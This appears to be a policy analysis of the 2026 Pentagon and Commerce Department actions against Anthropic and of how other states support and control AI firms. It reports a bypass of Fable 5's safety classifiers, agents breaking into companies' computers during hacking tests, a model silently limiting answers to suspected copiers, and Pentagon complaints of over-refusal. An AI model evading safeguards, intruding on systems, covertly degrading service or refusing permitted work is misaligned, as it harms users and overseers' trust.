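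The government can reasonably answer that a company can be both essential and a risk, because dependence on a supplier can be what makes it risky. A supplier's refusal can do serious harm only if the buyer depends on it. If a stationery company refused to supply the Pentagon because it objected to some military operations, the Pentagon could buy paper elsewhere the same day.

This answer is persuasive if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would refuse to help, but the government's conduct undermines it if the fear was sabotage.

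| What the government did | If it feared refusal | If it feared sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude | Makes sense, since this would overcome the refusal | Makes little sense, since a saboteur would be supplying the models |
| Planned to keep Claude for up to six months | Makes sense, since finding a replacement takes time | Hard to explain, except as a gamble while replacing it |
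| Told Anthropic on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal | Makes sense, since new terms would remove the limits | Hard to explain, since a contract doesn't stop secret tampering |
| Discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos in April | Makes sense for work that the two limits don't affect | Hard to explain |

In Lin's court, however, the government argued mainly that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. It said this danger would remain whatever the contract allowed. The government may have had little choice, because Section 3252 is about sabotage and subversion by an adversary, and a fear of refusal would not have been enough. But the government's own conduct fitted the sabotage explanation worst. Lin was right to infer from this that officials didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The same conduct is much weaker evidence of whether they sincerely feared being refused,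 which was the more relevant fear under the majority's reading of Section 4713.

The argument from dependence also has a weakness. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. If he did, the Pentagon did not depend heavily on Claude and could have switched suppliers without designating Anthropic. But if Claude could do things no other model could, excluding it left the armed forces with worse tools. Dependence is a good reason to worry about a supplier, but also to find an alternative before cutting that supplier off.

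### What the designations bar, and the request for a rehearing

After the September ruling, only one of the government's four measures still had a court's approval.

| Measure | What it barred | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Lin ruled that the agencies carrying it out had acted unlawfully, and approved a permanent injunction |
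| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any business between Anthropic and the military's contractors, even on civilian work | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Section 3252 designation | Supplying certain national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Unlawful |
| Section 4713 designation | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, by the Pentagon or its contractors | Upheld |

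The surviving designation covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A defence contractor may still use Claude for its civilian customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it. But the heads of other agencies can also use Section 4713, so they could try to apply the majority's broad definition against their own suppliers.

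Accounts differ on how far the Pentagon has cut ties with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude in March. But the government argued in Lin's court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have expired at the start of September, but Lin's temporary order in March had blocked one of the two designations behind the deadline.

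On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and precedents. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that a week later the former CIA director and defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

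Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the full court declined to hear similar cases. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote. The panel had delayed the effect of its own ruling, but this did little for Anthropic because the designation had been in force since March and the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend it.

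## Does restricting a home company's models make a country safer?

The Pentagon's designations limited what the US government and its contractors could buy from Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who in the world could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and most users lost access for 18 days. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time Washington had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. The episode is a useful test of whether such restrictions make a country safer, although it was short and much of the evidence is still secret.

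### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch and deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

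Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the Commerce Department's order. The administration may also have acted because of reports, mentioned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around.

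The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the central passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", including people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans' access to the two models as well, but kept its older models online.

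Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Most of the administration's account comes from unnamed officials in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also includes Anthropic's replies.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the bypass was | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It gave users nothing that weaker public models couldn't already do |
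| How the company first responded | It brushed off the concerns and said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| What officials asked for | A fix for a security problem | Withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| Why it ended in an order | The company's "recklessness" and its reluctance to engage | A misunderstanding, since the company never refused to fix anything |

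The two accounts of the phone calls may conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company can be willing to repair a product but unwilling to withdraw it before seeing the evidence. Officials who believed the public had just got hold of a powerful hacking tool would probably have seen that reluctance as stalling.

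Sources also told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the first test of Trump's 2 June order on frontier models. That order ruled out a mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) considered a de facto licensing system.

### The terms on which Commerce lifted the order

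Anthropic's senior staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed around 100 American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

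Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to lend staff to help with the testing, provide computing power for government research and report serious bypasses quickly.

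It is less clear which of these steps satisfied Commerce. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* on Lutnick's letter, where he wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". Almost any precaution could meet that description. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what the company had changed to address the government's concerns, particularly about foreign users. Those users regained access to Fable 5, and neither side has described any nationality check, which suggests that their nationality was not the main problem.

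Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the order and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Without answers, other developers can't learn from Anthropic's experience how to avoid an order or get one lifted.

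### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls usually apply when something leaves the country or a foreigner obtains it. Neither happens in the ordinary way when someone in Toronto uses Fable 5. The model's weights stay where they are while Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer to the user's question.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies supplying certain Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

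Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order also covered Canadians and Britons. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used that power before.

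Neither provision settles whether access to a model is an export. To restrict foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to them. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling a chatbot's reply a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". If the essay is right, Commerce had no authority over ordinary foreign users in the United States. It had a better case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

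The Commerce Department could answer that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy the model through distillation, as Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule exempts object code anyway. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access count as release when the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't.

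That is a good reading of the existing rules, but it doesn't settle what the rules should be. If copying a product by distillation proves much cheaper than reverse engineering it, the government would have a reason to treat distillation differently. Even then, that would justify limits on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, not a ban on every foreigner.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the difficulty about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order applied to the models themselves, regardless of what people asked them.

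The Commerce Department might have had a simpler route if it had listed the models as controlled items. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the department withdrew under Trump in May 2025. The November rule on rented chips mostly avoids the problem, because shipping chips to a foreign data centre is an export in the ordinary sense.

#### The Legion lawsuit

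Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It sells drafting and case-management software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have hurt Legion even if Anthropic had managed to keep serving Americans. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

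Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control law and the law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", which the emergency law protects from such controls. Anthropic took no part in the suit and publicly thanked the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter, in contrast to its lawsuits against the Pentagon.

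Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed this on 31 July. The suit therefore left the legal question open, and Commerce could try the same theory again. A short order is hard to challenge in court because the customer's reason for suing may disappear before a judge can rule.

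### What the government gained

The most valuable thing the order could have done is prevent an attack. If the officials were right about the bypass, the shutdown kept a dangerous tool from criminals and foreign spies while Anthropic repaired it. Attackers lost very little if Anthropic was right, because they could do the same things with other models.

Anthropic has offered more evidence for its version. It reports that every other model it tested could reproduce the most serious finding in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that result, but anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat the test. On 23 July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and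 after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", even though Commerce had just acted against them.

The form of the order was also poorly suited to the danger, because a bypass works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American hacker could have kept using Fable 5 while British safety researchers lost access. The order dealt with the bypass only because Anthropic couldn't comply with it as written. Suspending Fable 5 for everyone until it was repaired would have addressed the stated concern better, but export control law gives officials no obvious way to order that.

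The government's earlier access to future models may last longer than the repair. Officials who receive a model early, along with its safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff, have a better chance of finding a problem before the model is released to the public. It is unclear how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, and its promises are voluntary and, by its own description, a mixture of that existing work and new proposals.

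The order seems to have influenced Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, as well. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* links OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to the confusion over Anthropic's case. A government that wants to examine models before release may count this as a success. But developers may hesitate to report weaknesses in their own models if the likely response is a worldwide shutdown. The best way to counter that is a predictable review process like the one Rasser proposes.

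### What defenders lost

Mythos 5 was a tool for finding and repairing weaknesses in software, so the order took it away from people the government wanted to have it. The NSA was using it and was among those affected. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them.

Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, says time mattered because the administration's own plan was to let American organisations fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had comparable AI. He cites estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the American ones. If defenders have only that long, 18 lost days are about 7 to 20% of their time. The organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June lost 14 days, or about 6 to 15%.

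These percentages are upper limits on the real loss, because defenders still had Anthropic's older models and other companies' products and lost only the extra help Mythos 5 would have given them. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired as a result. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". He overstates the case, because the shutdown also cut off anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5. His point is stronger for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already vetted its authorised users.

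Even if the government's account of the bypass is right, the case for suspending Mythos 5 was weaker than the case for suspending Fable 5. Unauthorised use could have justified suspending Mythos 5, but removing the unauthorised users would have been a more precise remedy. Lutnick came close to accepting this with his partial release on 26 June, which let trusted organisations resume work while Fable 5 stayed off.

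### Carney's warning and the Chinese alternatives

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that the same thing could happen again to countries that rely too heavily on certain models. Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody's done anything wrong" but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Carney, a former central banker, compared the danger to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

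He spoke shortly before the G7 summit in Evian, where one Brussels researcher expected the controls to be a "key topic" in the AI talks (Fortune, 2026). The timing was awkward for Washington, which was trying to persuade the same governments to buy American AI as a complete package. Buyers who have just seen the US government switch off the best models may reasonably want a second supplier.

Washington and Anthropic both gave foreign governments reason for distrust. On 11 June, the day before the order, Anthropic apologised after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users the company suspected of trying to copy the model. Ferren argues that allies won't adopt a model if either its developer or the US government can degrade or remove it without warning.

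Carney's remarks show that an allied leader was worried, but they don't show that Canada changed what it bought. A customer who wanted to leave Fable 5 could most easily have moved to an older Claude model or to OpenAI, and neither move would have reduced dependence on the United States. Switching to an open-weight model would have reduced it. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even the developer loses control of a model once it has published the weights.

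Chinese versions of such models were becoming a more realistic alternative. Nextgov reported at the end of June that they were beginning to show hacking skills similar to those of the major American models. In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Zimmermann (2026) described in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The three-to-eight-month estimate predates that release, so by then it may already have overstated the American companies' lead.

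Neither Ferren nor Nextgov gives figures for customers who moved to Chinese or open-weight models after June, so their warnings about lost trust remain predictions. Good evidence would compare customers' use of American and Chinese models before and after 12 June, ideally by country. That comparison would be hard to interpret after Kimi K3 appeared, because some customers would have switched to a better or cheaper model regardless of US policy.

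Kimi K3 can also support the opposite argument. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5 on a large scale, as a White House official alleged in July, foreign access to the model helped a Chinese rival. In that case, a lasting restriction aimed at Chinese developers might have done more for American security than cutting everybody off from Fable 5 for 18 days. It would have been difficult to enforce against customers who hid their identity, but it would have given Canadians and Britons much less reason to seek alternatives.

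### When a shutdown could be worth the cost

On the public evidence, the June order probably did little to stop attackers. Its main benefit was to give the government more influence over later releases, which the government might have gained by negotiating. That judgement depends heavily on Anthropic's tests. If Amazon's unpublished report showed that ordinary users could access abilities unique to Mythos 5, even a two-week shutdown might have been worth the disruption.

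Officials would also gain far more from switching off a model that could do serious harm in a way no other available model could, especially if its developer couldn't repair it while people were using it. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 would not be substitutes for someone trying to do that harm. Officials would still need a way to tell such a model from Fable 5 within hours. In June they had a letter that contained no distinction between a hostile intelligence service and a Canadian programmer, along with one company's findings and another company's denial.

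## How China, Europe and middle powers combine support and control

The Pentagon used Claude on Anthropic's terms for about two years before it decided it could not accept them. Other governments have had fewer public fights with the AI companies they support. They may have found a better way to combine support with control, such as settling the conditions before a company becomes important. Another possible reason is that their companies have little hope of winning in court or are too small to refuse the government's demands. The mix of reasons differs among China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

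### China's national team and its successors

In 2017, China's science ministry chose four companies and assigned each a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. They gained official status and were supposed to open their tools to smaller developers. By August 2019, this "national team" had 15 members, including Huawei.

Membership gave Alibaba little protection. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and Alibaba said it accepted the penalty. China has also clashed with its champions, then, but these disputes tend to be short because a company in Alibaba's position gains little by fighting.

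The Chinese government controls AI companies mainly when they release models to the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Research and purely internal use are exempt, so a developer can train a model without registering it.

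Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Chinese officials use the 95% requirement partly to suppress political speech. The 5% limit is more useful for other governments. The Pentagon complained that Claude refused too much, and a limit on refusals in the original contract would have given both sides a threshold to test against.

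China supports AI companies largely by finding them customers and cutting the cost of computing power. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Several cities issue vouchers that cover part of what companies pay to rent computing power. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install its models. Officials did not have to predict DeepSeek's success, as the 2017 approach would have required.

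### Whether steering slows Chinese models

A frontier company usually understands its options for chips, data and training methods better than a ministry does. Critics of heavy state steering argue that the more of these choices officials make, the further the company's models will fall behind.

DeepSeek is a good example of how China combines support and control. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and postponed the model. Beijing kept pushing for Chinese chips, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money.

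Chinese models have still stayed close to the frontier. In November 2026, a South Korean official compared countries by their best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The United States scored 63 and China 60, according to the Korean news report *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"* (안, 2026).

A three-point gap suggests that Chinese steering has not been ruinous so far, but it is weak evidence of what heavier steering would do. DeepSeek recovered by going back to the chips that officials wanted it to give up. Some Chinese developers may also have caught up by distilling American models, and American chip controls have probably held others back. Beijing may in any case accept slower progress, since a company that can train on Chinese chips is less vulnerable to the next American export rule.

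### Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale

China steers even companies that have left the country. Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. Manus runs on other companies' models, so Butterfly Effect is not a frontier AI company. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Butterfly Effect began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, then became a Singapore company in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China.

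Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its previous valuation. Chinese officials began a review soon afterwards, and in the spring they blocked the deal on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, reportedly ordered Meta to reverse the purchase (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*). Meta had said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

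By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the sale and gave them until 23 August to make copies. The founders were back in control by September, but *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) described the ownership as unsettled, with Tencent under discussion as a possible largest shareholder.

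*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, calls this a "rare unwinding" of a prominent cross-border deal. When Trump stopped Broadcom from buying Qualcomm, the deal had not gone through and Qualcomm wanted his protection. Manus's owners, by contrast, had chosen to sell, and Meta had already owned the company for months. Beijing probably had leverage because the founders and much of the technology came from China, where the government also restricts foreign travel by some AI staff. If Tencent becomes the main owner, the order will have moved Manus from an American buyer to a member of the 2017 national team.

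### Mistral and its backers

France has supported Mistral with far fewer visible conditions. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a shareholder. In February 2025 President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The agreement is less than a year old, so there has been little time for a dispute like the Pentagon's over permitted uses.

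Mistral has also used its political influence to argue for lighter rules. In 2023 the EU was deciding whether its AI Act should impose duties on general-purpose models or only on the products people build with them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wanted the law to focus on products. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned against strict duties on models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers that would at first carry no penalties.

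The December compromise gave them only part of what they wanted. It kept binding duties on models but reserved the strictest for those above the computing threshold. Mistral's influence on this outcome is hard to tell, because Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, to protect. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so often that an independent European company needed protection.

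Mistral's largest investor is now European. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion funding round. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, so ASML got a stake of about 11%. The investment was private and gave no government new powers over Mistral.

ASML is a better European example of support combined with control. The Dutch government requires the company to get licences to export advanced machines and does not let it sell its best ones to China. In 2024 it also announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, partly to stop ASML from expanding elsewhere. ASML has complained about the export restrictions but has stayed, and the Netherlands has not called it a threat. The restrictions apply to particular machines and destinations, so the government can tighten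 them without judging the company.

Backing from the French government and ASML has kept Mistral in business, but the company has not caught up with the leading AI companies. South Korea came third in the November country ranking with a score of 47, so no French model scored above 47. Mistral is also worth far less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

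Europe divides the promotion and regulation of AI companies between different authorities, a separation that Washington lacks. French officials promote Mistral, but the European Commission enforces the AI Act against the most capable models and decides whether Mistral has broken it. The Commission also has no army to equip with the models it regulates.

In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins during tests of the models' hacking skills, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Euronews covered the inquiry under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

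On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The incidents affected Hugging Face and three other companies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a safety exercise falls under this exclusion. The Commission could answer that a test stops being internal once the model breaks into somebody else's computers, and that the act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. The second argument is weaker if the model was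 not yet on the market.

This procedure is much gentler than the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. The two companies have had about two months to respond to the Commission, and they could challenge a fine in the EU's courts. But if the agents had still been loose, five months would have been far too long to go without a formal investigation.

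Both companies the Commission is targeting are American, which may look like protection for Mistral. The Commission can reasonably reply that both admitted to the break-ins. A similar incident at Mistral would test its impartiality better, because France would then have a strong reason to ask for leniency.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea decided in 2025 to choose its champions by competition. The government wanted home-grown models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen groups of companies applied and the government picked five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to test them about every six months, drop the weakest and give more resources to the rest, until two remained.

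The project's total budget was about $350 million. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams, and spent about $45 million on data. The government also offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

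In return, the teams had to build their models from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver because its model used ready-made components for processing images and sound. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that Naver could have used open designs if it had reset the weights and trained them itself. Kan and colleagues add that the components came from Alibaba, and that the government clarified this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver accepted the decision and did not appeal.

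NC AI had finished last, so the contest was now one team short. The government ran an extra selection and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

#### How the best model came last

When the second round ended in August 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif even though it had by far the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts for 35 and users for 25, as Lee (2026) explains in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

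Motif complained that the ministry's formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. That fits a simple conversion in which a model scoring 47 out of 100 gets 47% of the 25 points. The ministry could instead have given the best model all 25 points and scaled the others against it. The table compares the two methods, using the total scores from *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), a column on a Korean technology site.

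| Team | Index score | Points out of 25 | Actual total | Total if the best model got all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 | 65.8 | 79.1 |

Under the second method, Motif would have advanced and LG would have been eliminated. Neither method is obviously right. The ministry wanted models that people would find useful as well as capable, and it had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them. But a contest this close can be decided by a technical choice that few people notice beforehand.

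Kan and colleagues also criticise the rest of the scoring. Users knew whose model they were testing, which may have helped the famous brands. The experts graded vague qualities such as "future plans", and reportedly worried that Motif's foreign investors might take its technology abroad, although every team had to publish its model. The ministry looked into a suspicion that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis found no sign of this, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

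Motif asked for the detailed scores and the reasoning behind them, and said it didn't want its place back. The ministry released the totals that evening. Two weeks later, the ministry rejected the objection, reportedly in a letter that gave no specific reasons, and promised to explain separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*).

#### A second project ten times the size

The three remaining competitors each received six months' use of chips, worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) in rent. By then the government doubted its plan. Officials had seen from Anthropic's Mythos how quickly frontier AI was advancing, and in October they announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the original budget.

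*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government would invest in return for shares, so that the public could benefit from any profits, and that companies would have to match its investment. Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The vice minister in charge admitted that the earlier tournament had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated". This time the government might pool the best developers in one company.

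The original contest continues, with two winners due in February 2027, but some experts doubt that it still has a purpose. One professor expects businesses and public bodies to use the frontier model as soon as it exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

The results so far are mixed. Motif spent about $15 million on computing to train its model, which Kan and colleagues call the best open model from outside China. But in November, South Korea's best score was about 75% of the best American score, short of the 95% target. In October, 91% of South Koreans who used AI apps used ChatGPT.

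### What G42 gave up for American chips

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has to satisfy both the UAE and American governments. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so it has no trouble getting support at home. It also needs American chips, and in 2023 American officials feared that technology would leak to Beijing through its links with Chinese companies such as Huawei.

G42 responded by removing Chinese equipment and selling its investments in Chinese companies. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies gave both governments assurances about security.

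In November 2025 the US government let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The website of KFGO, a radio station, put the value of that many chips at about $1 billion. In July 2026 the department exempted G42 and its subsidiary Core42 from licence requirements for AI chips.

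It is less clear that G42 earned the second decision by keeping its chips secure. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) gives largely diplomatic reasons: the UAE had helped the United States against Iran, traded heavily with it and invested over $1 trillion there. These may be good reasons to reward an ally, but they don't show whether anyone could divert the chips.

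Under the same rule, officials would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Even if the payment did not influence the rule, officials could have answered her more easily if they had published security criteria and MGX had met them.

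### Four ways to choose, pay, restrict and settle

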